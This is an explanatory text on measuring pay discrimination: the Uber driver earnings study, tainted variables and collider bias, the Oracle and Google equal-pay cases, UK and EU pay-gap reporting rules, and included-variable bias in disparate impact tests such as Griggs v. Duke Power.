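*The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) analysed the earnings of more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Women earned about 7% less per hour than men. Uber's software does not use gender to allocate trips, so this gap could not come from a manager who preferred men. The researchers, who included current and former Uber employees, attributed the whole gap to three factors.

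The Uber study used a Gelbach decomposition, which measures each factor's contribution as the difference between men and women in that factor, multiplied by the factor's effect on earnings in an equation that includes all the factors. Unlike when controls are added in stages, as Farber did, the share of the gap attributed to each factor doesn't depend on the order in which the analyst adds them.

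In a summary on Uber's website, Cook and colleagues attribute half of the pay gap to speed, since men drove 2.2% faster and so completed trips sooner. Another third came from experience, because drivers earn more as they learn where and when to work, and the average man had completed more trips. The rest came from location, as men drove more in places with higher surge prices and shorter waits.

The share of the pay gap attributed to speed is puzzling. Half of the 7% gap is 3.5%, but driving 2.2% faster should raise hourly earnings by about 2.2% at most. The shares may refer to a smaller gap in Chicago, where the researchers did most of their detailed work.

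A gender-blind formula cannot produce any further difference once an analyst controls for everything that affects pay under it, so it is less surprising that the factors explain the whole gap. The study could still have found discrimination by riders, who can cancel when they see a driver's name, but it found no significant effect of such cancellations on the gap.

In an early version of the paper, the researchers described Uber as a setting "with no gender discrimination". A textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, *A broader view of discrimination*, accepts their numbers but disputes that description, arguing that each of the three factors could itself reflect discrimination.

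Experience is the most important example. Men and women learned at the same rate from a given number of trips, but women left the platform sooner and drove fewer hours each week while they stayed. The chapter raises the possibility that harassment by riders drove some of them away. If it did, controlling for experience would count its effect as a legitimate explanation for the earnings gap. The chapter also notes that the gap in participation, a factor of 2.7, is far larger than the gap in hourly earnings, so studying earnings alone would miss most of the harm.

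Safety also affects where women drive. They were less likely to work in areas that were more dangerous and more lucrative. According to the study, this was almost entirely because women lived in safer areas and drove near home. But where people live depends partly on what they can afford and where they feel safe. Turning down dangerous work is a choice, but a man in the same city may not have to make it.

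On driving speed, the chapter suggests that riders may give lower ratings to women who drive aggressively, and that faster driving may be worse service because it causes more accidents. The second point is stronger because it does not depend on how riders treat women. If men earn more by exceeding the speed limit, speed explains the pay gap but is not something Uber ought to reward.

The chapter offers these as possibilities and does not measure them. Uber could test the one about harassment by comparing how soon women stop driving after a reported incident with how soon other women in the same area stop. The chapter also lists remedies Uber could adopt without settling whether the gap is discrimination. It could make harassment easier to report, warn drivers who speed, and teach newcomers the strategies that experienced drivers have worked out.

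### Tainted variables: when the employer decides the level

Uber did not decide how fast its drivers drove or where they lived, but a conventional employer decides who holds which title and level. If it discriminates in that decision, level becomes a tainted variable. Controlling for it can hide discrimination, as in the example of the ten firms' chief executives, or make the victims look favoured.

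Suppose a company scores its employees' performance fairly, and both men's and women's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The company promotes men to the senior level if they score above 70, but women only if they score above 80. It pays juniors $50,000 and seniors $80,000, plus $200 per point scored. Men are then paid $69,000 on average, and women $66,000.

| What the analyst controls for | Women's pay compared with men's |
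|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,000 less |
| Level | $1,000 more |
| Score | $3,000 less |
| Level and score | No difference |

All of the $3,000 comes from the unfair promotions, which leave a tenth of the women earning $30,000 less than men with the same scores. Controlling for level makes it look as if the company favours women, because women who score between 70 and 80 stay junior. This raises the average score of junior women to 40, against 35 for junior men, and that of senior women to 90, against 85 for senior men. Statisticians call this collider bias, a misleading association that appears when an analyst holds fixed something that two other factors both affect. Here the analyst holds level fixed, and both sex and performance affect it.

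Adding the score as well as the level removes the apparent advantage, but the result is then zero, which is still wrong if the complaint is about promotion. Only the analyses that leave out level find the $3,000. (Research on police stops calls the error of controlling for a factor that does not justify the difference included-variable bias.)

Controlling for the score works in this example because the score is fair. If supervisors marked women down, the score would be biased too, and controlling for it would hide part of the gap. Controls that describe people before the employer made any decision about them, such as education and earlier jobs, are less open to this objection, but they are also less informative about the work people do now.

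An analyst who suspects that level is tainted can test this by treating level as the outcome. In the made-up company, men and women with scores between 70 and 80 hold different levels, which is direct evidence about promotion. A claim about promotion can still fail in court. In a case against Twitter, the plaintiff's expert testified that the company promoted women less often and after longer waits, but he conceded that he did not know why. Grundy and colleagues recount that the court refused to let the case proceed as a class action because neither he nor the plaintiff had identified a uniform policy behind the difference.

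### A causal model of the case for controlling

The argument for including job variables is that the law concerns how an employer treats people who do similar work. In a 1996 case against Bethlehem Steel, a court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had remained the same".

Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), who quote that case in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, use a simple causal model to work out when controlling gives the right answer. In their model, pay (Y) depends on discrimination in the workplace (D_w) and on human capital (H), an index of education, occupation and similar characteristics. Human capital depends on group membership (G), partly through people's preferences and partly through discrimination in education and access to occupations (D_h):

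Y = κ × D_w + θ × H + noise

D_w = G + δ × H + noise

H = γ × G + λ × D_h + noise

D_h = G + noise

The Greek letters measure the strength of each effect. In particular, κ is the effect of workplace discrimination on pay, γ is the effect of preferences on human capital, and λ is the effect of discrimination on human capital. Nobody can observe D_w or D_h directly, so the researchers substitute them out:

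Y = κ × G + (κδ + θ) × H + noise

H = (γ + λ) × G + noise

A regression of pay on group and human capital therefore recovers κ, the effect of discrimination in setting wages. A regression on group alone gives

κ + (γ + λ) × (κδ + θ)

which mixes discrimination at work, discrimination before work and preferences.

For example, let H count job grades, each worth $4,000, and let δ be zero. Suppose workplace discrimination costs women $3,000 and they hold jobs 1.5 grades lower on average. The raw gap is $3,000 + 1.5 × $4,000 = $9,000, and controlling for grade correctly leaves $3,000. But we cannot tell from the data how much of the other $6,000 is due to discrimination. If discrimination accounted for one grade of the difference and preferences for half a grade, the true total effect of discrimination would be $7,000. The regression results would be the same if those proportions were reversed.

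Chernozhukov and colleagues cite economists who object to controlling for education and occupation in these regressions because both are responses to discrimination. In causal terms, they are mediators. The raw gap measures the total effect of discrimination only if γ is zero, meaning that preferences don't affect which jobs people hold. Chernozhukov and colleagues think most economists would not accept that assumption.

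Their own result also depends on two strong assumptions. Human capital must capture every difference in productivity between the groups, and nothing unmeasured may affect both human capital and pay. In the made-up promotions example, the second assumption fails when the analyst does not have the performance scores, because performance affects both level and pay, so controlling for level falsely showed women with a $1,000 pay advantage. Chernozhukov and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not deal with hiring or promotion.

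The model is therefore most persuasive for characteristics that people bring to a job. An employer that played no part in women's schooling can reasonably ask a court to control for schooling. But if H includes a job level that the employer assigned, the employer is also responsible for part of λ, and κ leaves that part out.

Payroll data also leave out people who turned down an offer or left, and no control can correct for this. If the women who received the lowest offers turned them down, average pay among the women on the payroll will be higher than the average offer to women. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe one response, which is to study a group in which nearly everyone works. Economists who did this still found a wage gap.

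### The Labor Department's case against Oracle

Courts had to decide these questions for Oracle, a large software company that sells to the US government. The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) brought a case against Oracle in January 2017. The case arose under Executive Order 11246, which forbade federal contractors to discriminate (U.S. Department of Labor Office of Administrative Law Judges, *Order Granting Conditional Leave to File Second Amended Complaint*, 2019). HR Dive (2020) puts the department's claim at $400 million.

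The department first ran regressions within job functions, which are broad divisions such as product development or support. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw lists job title, full-time status, exemption from overtime rules and Oracle's "global career level" among the controls. In the case that went to trial, the department alleged that Oracle intentionally underpaid women in three functions, and Asian and African American employees in one. It also alleged that Oracle steered these groups into lower-paying jobs and based starting pay on what people had earned before.

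Oracle replied that people with the same title could do different work. One engineer might maintain an old product while another built a new one that required scarcer skills. After a trial in December 2019, Judge Richard Clark largely agreed. Kaylin reports in *OFCCP Experiences Major Loss in Oracle Audit Case* that the judge found that jobs differed by product and skill and that a person's organization within Oracle mattered.

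In September 2020 Clark recommended dismissing all three claims. JD Supra's *Tuesday September 22, 2020* (2020), a commentary hostile to the department, quotes his criticism of the department's economist, Janice Madden. He called her analysis "highly aggregated" and wrote that it did not compare people who did similar work. He also found her measures of education and experience too rough to capture what Oracle paid for. NT Lakis' *Pay Discrimination Ruling by ALJ in Oracle* adds that the department left out factors Oracle used to set pay.

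Grundy and colleagues quote Clark as accepting that statistics alone can establish an initial case, but only if they "eliminate the most common nondiscriminatory explanations". The department did not have to rule out every innocent explanation. This standard is sensible where the employer has usable records of the common explanations. Kaylin reports that Oracle had handed over more than 85 million fields of data, but those fields do not necessarily describe each person's work.

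If Oracle had pushed women towards lower-paying products, then product would have been a tainted variable and Madden would have been right to leave it out. The department tried to prove this with its steering claim, but Clark found that Madden's analysis "did not examine how an individual came to hold a particular job". He thought this depended mainly on which job the person had applied for, which she had not taken into account. He also found little evidence of steering apart from the statistics. An analyst can argue that a control is tainted, but the judge in this case expected evidence of the tainting beyond a pay gap.

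The claim about earlier pay failed for a similar reason. Madden found that starting pay correlated with prior pay, but Clark held that this did not prove causation. If other employers valued the same skills as Oracle, people who had earned more before would earn more at Oracle even if no manager asked about their previous salary. Clark also found that Oracle had no policy of relying on prior pay.

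The U.S. Department of Labor decided not to appeal. In its *Statement by OFCCP Director Craig Leen Regarding Updates Between OFCCP and Oracle* (2020), Leen said that an appeal was unlikely to succeed and that OFCCP no longer evaluated pay in the way Clark had rejected. The case closed on December 9, 2020, according to the department's *FOIA Frequently Requested Records*.

### The private lawsuit against Oracle

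Women who had worked at Oracle brought their own case in June 2017 under California's Equal Pay Act. Their economist, David Neumark, compared women and men with the same job code, a narrower comparison than Madden's. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *Recent developments in gender-discrimination class actions*, there were about 200 such codes.

ITPro's *Oracle accused of underpaying its female staff by $13,000 per year* gives the resulting gaps. Women received 3.8% less in base pay, 13% less in bonuses and 33% less in stock, which came to an average of $13,000 a year. An analysis of salaries alone would have missed most of this. (A news report excerpted in UCI School of Social Sciences' *Oracle women score major win in court battle over equal pay* (2020) gives 13% as the gap in earnings as a whole, but in the women's motion it is the gap in bonuses.)

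Oracle asked the court to exclude Neumark's study, but Judge V. Raymond Swope refused. He found that Neumark had a reasonable basis for his opinion that education, earlier experience, time at Oracle and performance scores did not explain the pay gap. In April 2020 Swope allowed more than 4,100 women to sue as a class. They worked in three of Oracle's 15 job functions, as Hemenway explains in *California Superior Court Grants Class Certification*. A jury would have to decide whether people with the same job code did similar work.

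This is consistent with Clark's ruling five months later. Swope was deciding whether thousands of women could bring their claims together, not whether Oracle had underpaid them. The two laws also divide the burden of proof differently. The department had to prove either intent or a policy that disadvantaged women, so the missing factors defeated its case. Under the California law, employees need only show that they earned less for "substantially similar" work. The employer must then prove that permitted factors account for the whole difference, so the employer has to put forward the controls.

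That division of the burden later led to the end of the class action. In July 2022 Swope withdrew his permission for it because he saw no manageable way for Oracle to present its defence. Grundy and colleagues report that he thought the defence depended on managers' testimony about their reasons for each person's pay, which a statistical model could not replace. By then he also doubted that job codes could show that people did similar work. European legislators face the same difficulty when they define categories of workers whose jobs are of equal value.

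The California Civil Rights Department supported the women's appeal in its *Application for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2023), arguing that Swope had looked for individual harm in a claim about harm to a group. It proposed a trial in phases, beginning with the statistical evidence that applied to everyone. It warned that almost no claim that relied on statistics could go ahead if courts insisted on hearing about each manager's decision. That is a serious objection, because a small bias spread over thousands of decisions may be visible only in the total. But an average cannot show which women Oracle underpaid, so deciding what each was owed would require some individual evidence.

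The agency also notes in its brief that California law no longer lets employers use prior pay to justify a pay difference. Suppose a woman earned $90,000 in her last job because her employer discriminated, while an equally skilled man earned $100,000 in his. A company that offers each of them 10% more than their prior pay will pay her $99,000 and him $110,000. Controlling for prior pay reduces this gap to zero, even though the new employer has carried the old discrimination forward. The legislature settled whether prior pay is an acceptable explanation, which a regression cannot determine.

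The parties settled in February 2024, so no court decided whether the gaps that Neumark found were discriminatory. The plaintiffs' lawyers announced in *Plaintiffs and Oracle Agree to $25 Million Settlement* (2024) that Oracle would pay $25 million to about 4,000 women. Each would receive about $6,250 before legal fees, less than half of what the women said they lost in a single year. An independent expert will also analyse the jobs at Oracle, which may provide better evidence of which jobs are similar than either side had.

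### Google: equal pay within a level, unequal levels

The dispute at Google was partly about how the company assigned employees' initial levels. Kelly Ellis, one of three former employees who sued in 2017, alleged that Google had hired her at Level 3, the usual level for new graduates, although she had four years' experience. Weeks later, she said, it hired a man with similar experience at Level 4.

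Google's annual pay review could not have detected this, because it compared people within the same job code, and people at different levels had different codes. In March 2019 the company reported that it had raised the pay of men in one large group of software engineers because of the review. Both claims could be true if Google paid some men at Level 4 less than women at the same level, and placed other women at Level 3 who belonged at Level 4. As in the made-up company, those women would be unusually experienced for their level, so a comparison within levels could make them look well paid.

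The lawsuit's best-known figure has the same limitation. Neumark, who also worked for the women suing Google, calculated that they earned about $16,794 less a year than men with the same job code and location, according to UCI School of Social Sciences' *Google women seek class-action status for gender-pay lawsuit* (2020). That figure excludes whatever Ellis lost because Google hired her at too low a level, which was part of the women's complaint. Controlling for level probably still helped them legally, since it answered the objection that they were comparing different jobs.

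Google argued, as Oracle had, that people with the same job code worked on different products. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *2026 Developments In Equal Pay Litigation Book* (2026), a San Francisco court held in response that work can be "substantially similar" without being identical. In May 2021 the court allowed a class action against Google and ruled that statistics could show whether the company had applied its pay factors consistently within job codes. Swope reached the opposite conclusion about Oracle's defence a year later. Google settled for $118 million in 2022, so no higher court resolved the disagreement.

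### Federal pay audits in 2025 and 2026

The federal government can no longer bring a case like the one against Oracle on the same legal basis, because President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on January 21, 2025. Days later the Labor Department told OFCCP to stop investigating and enforcing under the order. The office kept its duties under separate laws that protect disabled people and veterans, but it lost its authority to audit contractors' pay for differences by sex or race.

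Employees and the EEOC can still sue under the federal Equal Pay Act and the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination. Claims about neutral practices, such as the one about prior pay at Oracle, face a further obstacle since the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 against the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines. Cases are also harder to find now. OFCCP could select a contractor and demand its payroll records before anyone complained, whereas an employee who does not know what her colleagues earn may have no reason to suspect a problem.

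California still collects pay data from large employers every year. The reports give the number of employees in each pay band by sex, race and broad job category, so they can help identify employers worth investigating but cannot show whether a woman earns less than a man who does similar work.

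## Pay-gap reporting in Britain and the European Union

The cases against Oracle and Google began because employees or an agency suspected a problem. Reporting laws instead make every employer above a certain size calculate its pay gap, whether or not anyone has complained. Legislators therefore have to decide in advance whether to compare people in the same role. British employers publish gaps for the whole workforce, without adjusting for job role or any other factor. European Union law requires similar figures, plus a separate gap for each group of employees who do the same work or work of equal value.

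### What British employers publish

Any employer in England, Scotland or Wales with 250 or more employees must report every year, according to the government's guidance, *Gender pay gap reporting*. A companion guide, *Making your calculations*, sets out the arithmetic:

mean gap = (men's average hourly pay − women's average hourly pay) / men's average hourly pay

The median gap compares the pay of the middle man and the middle woman instead of the averages. Employers also publish both gaps for bonuses, and the share of men and of women who received a bonus. They then rank staff by hourly pay, divide the list into quarters, and publish the percentage of men and women in each. None of these figures adjusts for role, experience or hours.

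According to the guide, a gap of zero shows that "there is equal pay or bonuses between men and women". This equality applies only to the average or median, and does not mean that men and women receive equal pay for equal work.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) also estimates a national gap from a survey of employers. In April 2026 it was 12.3% for all employees, down from 13.0% a year earlier, and 6.8% for full-time employees, down from 7.2%, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Low pay has stopped falling for the first time in 15 years*. The gap for all employees is larger because more women than men work part-time, and part-time jobs tend to pay less per hour. Comparing only full-time employees therefore controls for one factor, part-time work. Among the highest-paid full-time employees, the gap grew from 14.9% in 2023 to 17.3% in 2026.

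Official figures may slightly understate the UK gender pay gap. Yanatma (2025), in *Academic research shows UK gender gap underestimated in official data for decades*, reported on a study that put the gap about one percentage point higher. The ONS replied that it had recently made improvements.

Some employers attribute their gaps mainly to who holds the senior posts. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the Office for National Statistics, says the representation of women in senior grades is the main driver for reducing its own gaps. The Central Bank of Ireland gives a similar explanation for a widening gap. Its median gap rose from 0.8% in 2024 to 9.3% in 2025 and 13.9% in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Gender pay gap widens at Central Bank to 13.9 per cent* (2026). The bank said that men and women were unevenly spread across its grades and that the gap was not due to unequal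 pay within roles.

A median can move this quickly when pay comes in steps. Suppose an employer has two grades, paying €60,000 and €70,000, and most of its men are in the higher one. If 51 of its 101 women are also in the higher grade, the middle woman earns €70,000 and the median gap is zero. If only 50 are, she earns €60,000 and the gap is 14.3%, so promoting one more woman would eliminate it. The bank's figures may have moved for other reasons, but a jump in the median gap is weak evidence that an employer has started treating women much worse.

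Britain is adding a duty to act on the figures. Under the Employment Rights Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, employers may publish equality action plans from April 2026 and must do so from 2027, according to Prowess, a network for women in business. The pay-gap measures stay the same, so an employer that wants a better headline figure still has to narrow the raw gap.

### How the EU directive defines equal value

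The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive (Directive 2023/970) requires employers to report a mean gap, a median gap and the share of men and women in each pay quarter, much as in Britain (European Parliament and Council, 2023). It adds a conditional measure, the gap within each "category of workers", which employers must report separately for basic pay and for extras such as bonuses. Each member state must write the directive's rules into its own law.

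A category contains all of an employer's workers who do the same work or work of equal value. Two jobs can have equal value even if they have nothing in common. The employer must compare jobs on skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and may add other criteria that are relevant to the job. It must agree the criteria with workers' representatives, if there are any. The criteria must not depend on sex, even indirectly, and employers must not undervalue soft skills.

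Employers often make this comparison by giving each job points. The table shows scores out of ten for two made-up jobs, warehouse worker and customer adviser. Most of the warehouse workers are men, and most of the customer advisers are women.

| | Skills | Effort | Responsibility | Working conditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse workers | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Customer advisers | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6.0 |

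If the four criteria count equally, the jobs have equal value and belong in one category. Suppose 80 men and 20 women work in the warehouse for €36,000 each, and 20 men and 80 women work as advisers for €32,000 each. Men in the category then average €35,200 and women €32,800, a gap of 6.8%. A comparison by job title would show no gap. The directive's comparison can therefore reveal that an employer pays less for work because women usually do it, which is the main difference from the job-code comparisons in the Oracle and Google cases.

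### Objective reasons and the 5% trigger

The directive allows employers to pay people in the same category differently if the difference rests on "objective, gender-neutral and bias-free criteria, such as performance and competence". It also includes seniority and skills development among the criteria for raising someone's pay over time. It gives no complete list of acceptable criteria, so courts will have to settle the harder cases.

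A criterion that looks neutral can still discriminate indirectly, and the employer must then show that it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. For example, a bonus for unbroken service would disadvantage women if more women than men had taken leave to care for children. The employer could not justify the bonus merely by saying that the same rule applies to everyone. Employers also may not ask applicants about their pay history, which makes prior pay harder to use as an explanation for a pay gap.

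An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives when all of the following are true:

1. Its report shows a difference of at least 5% between women's and men's average pay in any category.
2. It has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria.
3. It has not corrected the difference within six months of submitting the report.

The directive is less clear about who decides whether a justification is good enough. The binding article refers only to whether the employer has justified the difference. The introductory recitals, which guide how courts read the directive, also call for an assessment if the employer and the workers' representatives do not agree that the difference can be justified. Under the article alone, an employer might avoid an assessment just by declaring the difference justified, but under the recitals the representatives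 could force one by refusing to agree.

The assessment covers the proportion of women and men in each category, their average pay, the reasons for any differences, and how many people got a raise after returning from parental leave. The employer must then correct any unjustified differences within a reasonable time. This includes reviewing how it evaluates jobs, so an assessment can lead to changes in the categories. Public authorities may also exclude a company from contracts over an unjustified pay gap of more than 5%.

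The 5% test uses the difference in average pay within a category, before any adjustment for experience or performance. If women in a category average ten years' experience and men five, and both average €40,000, the gap is zero and the employer doesn't have to explain its pay. A wage regression that holds experience fixed might show that the women were underpaid.

The test also does not account for chance. Suppose an employer has 20 categories with 25 men and 25 women in each and ignores sex when setting pay, and individual pay varies around the category average with a standard deviation of 10%. The employer has about an 80% chance of finding a gap of at least 5%, in either direction, in at least one category. Conversely, the 2.8% gap that remained at Microsoft after controlling for job title would not reach the threshold, although chance does not plausibly explain it. Employers must also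 correct unjustified gaps below 5%, but such gaps do not trigger an assessment.

Unlike conditional demographic disparity (CDD), the directive's test looks at each category separately, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

### The ten firms as one employer

The ten firms from the opening example have 1,000 employees in total, so if they were a single employer, it would have to report under both systems. Its ten chief executives, eight men and two women, would each earn $500,000, and everyone else would earn $50,000. The table assumes that everyone works the same hours and no one gets a bonus.

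| | Result | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 9.4% | Public | Public |
| Median gap | 0% | Public | Public |
| Women in the top pay quarter | 49.2% | Public | Public |
| Gap among chief executives | 0% | Not required | Workers and authorities |
| Gap among other employees | 0% | Not required | Workers and authorities |
| Women among chief executives | 20% | Not required | Only in a joint pay assessment |

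The 250 people in the top pay quarter are the ten chief executives and 240 of the 990 employees who all earn $50,000. The British guidance tells employers to divide men and women with identical pay proportionally between quarters, which here puts 119 of the ordinary male employees and 121 of the female ones in the top quarter. Adding the eight male and two female chief executives gives 127 men and 123 women, so the quarter is 49.2% women. That share would be 50% if five of the chief executives were women, so the quarter figures almost completely hide the imbalance among chief executives.

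A British reader would see a mean gap of 9.4% and a median gap of zero. An experienced reader might guess that a few very high salaries caused the difference, but could not confirm from the published figures that men and women in the same role earn the same. The mean alone could also hide unequal pay. If eight of the ten chief executives were women, the employer could pay women in ordinary jobs about 11% less than men and still have a mean gap of zero. The median gap would then show the disparity, which is a good reason to publish both figures. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, warns that neither figure represents an organisation well when its pay range is wide, and here the top salary is ten times the lowest.

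The directive would supply the missing comparison only to some people. The employer must give the category figures to its workers, their representatives and the national monitoring body, but that body publishes only the other figures. Outsiders would therefore still see the 9.4% figure without the two zeros that put it in context, unless the employer chose to explain them.

Because both category gaps are zero, there would be no joint pay assessment, which is where the directive requires an employer to analyse the proportion of women in each category. If boards had refused to appoint women as chief executives, the 9.4% figure would be the only published sign of it, and the category figures would appear to show no discrimination.

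Even those figures may reveal an individual's pay when a category is small. If one of the two female chief executives learned the average pay of women in her category, she could work out what the other earned. Member states may therefore limit such information to workers' representatives, labour inspectors and equality bodies, who can advise a worker on a claim without telling her what individual colleagues earn.

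If the ten firms remained separate, each would have 100 employees, so none would have to report in Britain, and none would have to report in the EU until 2031. Each would have only one chief executive, so there would be nobody to compare that person with.

### How an employer could choose its categories

The employer groups its workers into categories and has an interest in the result. A commentary in The National Law Review warns that a joint pay assessment "can be costly and damaging" and suggests that employers look at the criteria behind their categories. This advice is sensible for an honest employer, but it is equally useful to one that wants to avoid an assessment.

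An employer's choice of weights can change which jobs are grouped together. Under the directive's recitals, employers should weigh the four criteria according to their relevance to a particular job. In the warehouse example, an employer could give effort and working conditions 30% each, and skills and responsibility 20% each. Warehouse workers would then score 6.3 and customer advisers 5.7. If the employer put scores from 5 to 5.9 in one category and from 6 to 6.9 in another, the two jobs would be in different categories. The 6.8% gap would then disappear from the report, even though nobody's pay had changed.

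An employer could also use its existing pay grades as categories. If everyone in a grade earns between €40,000 and €42,000, the largest possible gap within it is 4.8%, so the gap can never reach the threshold, however the employer assigns people to the grade. Comparing pay within such narrow grades comes close to controlling for pay itself. If the employer also promotes women less readily than equally good men, grade is a tainted variable, and women may even earn more on average than men within each grade.

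More extreme splits could leave only one sex in a category. There would then be no gap to report, even if the women in it were badly underpaid compared with men in other categories whose work has the same value.

The directive has several safeguards against this. Categories must not be arbitrary, and workers' representatives can see the employer's methods. A worker can ask for the average pay of men and women who do work of equal value to hers, and challenge the answer. If she has no real man to compare herself with in court, she can use statistics or argue how the employer would have treated a hypothetical one. An employer that has failed to meet its transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate, unless the failure was minor and clearly unintentional.

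These safeguards are strongest where workers have active representatives who understand job evaluation. Elsewhere, a worker would have to notice that a job with a different title, perhaps in another building, deserved the same score as hers, and she would have little reason to look because the reported pay gaps would be zero.

### The case for each kind of figure

The best argument for raw figures is that an employer cannot change them by redefining a job. They also include the effect of promotion and hiring, which a comparison within categories leaves out. Every employer uses the same formula, so journalists and job applicants can compare companies without judging thousands of classification schemes.

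However, hiring women can make an employer's raw figures look worse. If the combined employer in the example hired 100 more women on $50,000, the same pay as everyone else in that job, its mean gap would rise from 9.4% to 10.0%. And an employer whose cleaners are mostly women can often narrow its gap by transferring them to a contractor, even if the contractor pays them less. The public could not tell from either change whether women receive equal pay for equal work.

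Category figures answer that question more directly, and a worker could use them as evidence in a claim. But the narrower the categories, the more the comparison relies on the employer having put people in the right jobs. Broad categories rely on this less, but they compare people whose work differs, which was Oracle's objection to the Labor Department's analysis.

It is better to report both the overall gap and the gap within each job category, as the directive requires, because each figure covers a weakness in the other. But the public sees only the overall gap. If category gaps were also published where they would not identify anyone, along with women's share of each category, outsiders could distinguish the employer in the example from one that pays women less for the same job. They could also see the eight-to-two split.

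### Late laws and first reports

Member states had until June 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. By September 18, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale*. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had partly done so, and 13 other countries were working on drafts. Austria, Croatia, Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Luxembourg had not published any text.

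Spain has since issued a decree-law, which took effect on November 19. The law firm Littler, in *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, described the country as days away from completing the process.

The European Commission can take member states to court for missing such deadlines, but by mid-September it had not opened formal proceedings over this one. On September 25 it sent warning letters to governments for missing the deadlines for several other directives, on subjects from energy markets to human trafficking. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) does not list pay transparency among them.

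The first reports are due in June 2027 from employers with at least 150 workers. Those with 250 or more must then report every year, and those with 150 to 249 every three years. Employers with 100 to 149 workers start in June 2031. The 2027 reports cover pay in 2026, so employers in countries that still have no law are near the end of the first year they must report on.

### Has publication changed pay?

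British employers' average reported gap fell from 11.2% to 10.7% in the latest year, according to PwC's *UK gender pay gaps continue to narrow* (2026). This does not show that reporting caused the fall. The Office for National Statistics found that the national gap among full-time employees shrank by more than a quarter in the decade to 2025, and some of that decline might have happened without reporting.

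Economists have compared employers just above the size at which reporting becomes compulsory with those just below it, before and after the law took effect. If pay in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any new difference between them is an effect of the law. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2025) found that reporting in Britain closed 19% of the gender pay gap. At that rate, a gap of 15% would fall to about 12%. The gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly.

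In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (2022), Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues studied a 2006 Danish law that required firms with at least 35 employees to provide wage statistics broken down by sex. Compared with slightly smaller firms, the pay gap at these firms fell by two percentage points, or 13% of its earlier level, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly.

In Austria, reporting had no detectable effect on the gender pay gap. *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha, 2023) examines a 2011 law that requires larger firms to produce pay reports for internal use. Its estimates rule out a narrowing of more than 0.4 percentage points.

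One possible explanation is publicity, since British figures are public and Austrian reports stay inside the firm. Blundell and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the employers most exposed to public scrutiny narrowed their gaps the most. But Danish firms did not have to publish their statistics either, so publicity cannot be the whole explanation. If publicity matters, the directive's raw figures may affect pay more than its category figures, which only workers and authorities receive.

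In the British and Danish results, the gap also narrowed without a noticeable raise for most women. An employer that responds to a bad figure by holding back men's pay reduces inequality, but a woman it underpays is no better off unless it also corrects her salary. The directive's duty to remedy unjustified differences and compensate victims could help her where publication alone does not.

The evidence from all three studies is strongest for employers near the size thresholds, and large companies with many grades may respond differently. The directive will allow a new test, because employers with 150 workers must start reporting four years before those with 149.

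## Police stops in New York: controlling for too little or too much

An employer can hide a pay gap by choosing which workers to compare, and a researcher can accidentally hide one in the same way. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) argue that controlling for every factor in the data can conceal discrimination. Many studies do this on the assumption that more controls make a comparison fairer. Jung and colleagues propose a different method and apply it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York Police Department (NYPD) from 2008 to 2011. They have since revised the work as *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*.

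### Omitted and included variables

*Omitted-variable bias* arises when an analyst fails to control for a legitimate factor, such as a technical certificate that raises pay and that more men than women hold.

*Included-variable bias* is the error from controlling for a factor that does not justify a difference in treatment. An extreme example would be a study of sex discrimination that controlled for how deep people's voices are. This bias can come from tainted variables, such as a job level the employer assigned unfairly, but also from factors the decision-maker did not influence.

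It is hard to avoid both errors because many factors are partly legitimate. For example, a zip code can be a proxy for race and also contain information that a lender needs, so leaving it out risks omitted-variable bias and including it risks included-variable bias.

### Griggs v. Duke Power and business necessity

The standard example of included-variable bias comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. From 1955, the company considered employees for promotion only if they had a high school diploma, which excluded most of its black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance, so it held the requirement illegal, although it found no evidence that the company had adopted it to discriminate.

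Suppose 70% of a company's white employees and 30% of its black employees have diplomas, and both groups are equally experienced. The company promotes only people with diplomas, and among them it promotes half of each group, favouring the more experienced. It then promotes 35% of its white employees and 15% of its black ones. An analyst who controls for experience finds the whole gap of 20 percentage points. An analyst who also controls for the diploma finds no gap, because the company treats black and white employees with the same diploma and experience identically. (The figures are invented, but the model is the one Jung and colleagues use. In their notation the gap is ρ/2, where ρ is the correlation between being black and having a diploma, here −0.4.)

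The second analyst has shown that the company did not use race directly. But the complaint in *Griggs* was about the diploma requirement, and controlling for the diploma assumes that the requirement is justified.

Courts have since developed the disparate impact doctrine into a test with three parts:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group.
2. The defendant must show that a legitimate goal justifies the practice. In employment law, this means that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
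3. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying a workable alternative that does less harm to the group.

In the example, the promotion rates of 35% and 15% would satisfy the first part of the test. The company would then have to show that the jobs require what a diploma certifies. If it succeeded, employees could still propose a short skills test that identified good candidates equally well and excluded fewer black employees. Controlling for the diploma in a regression from the start skips the second part.

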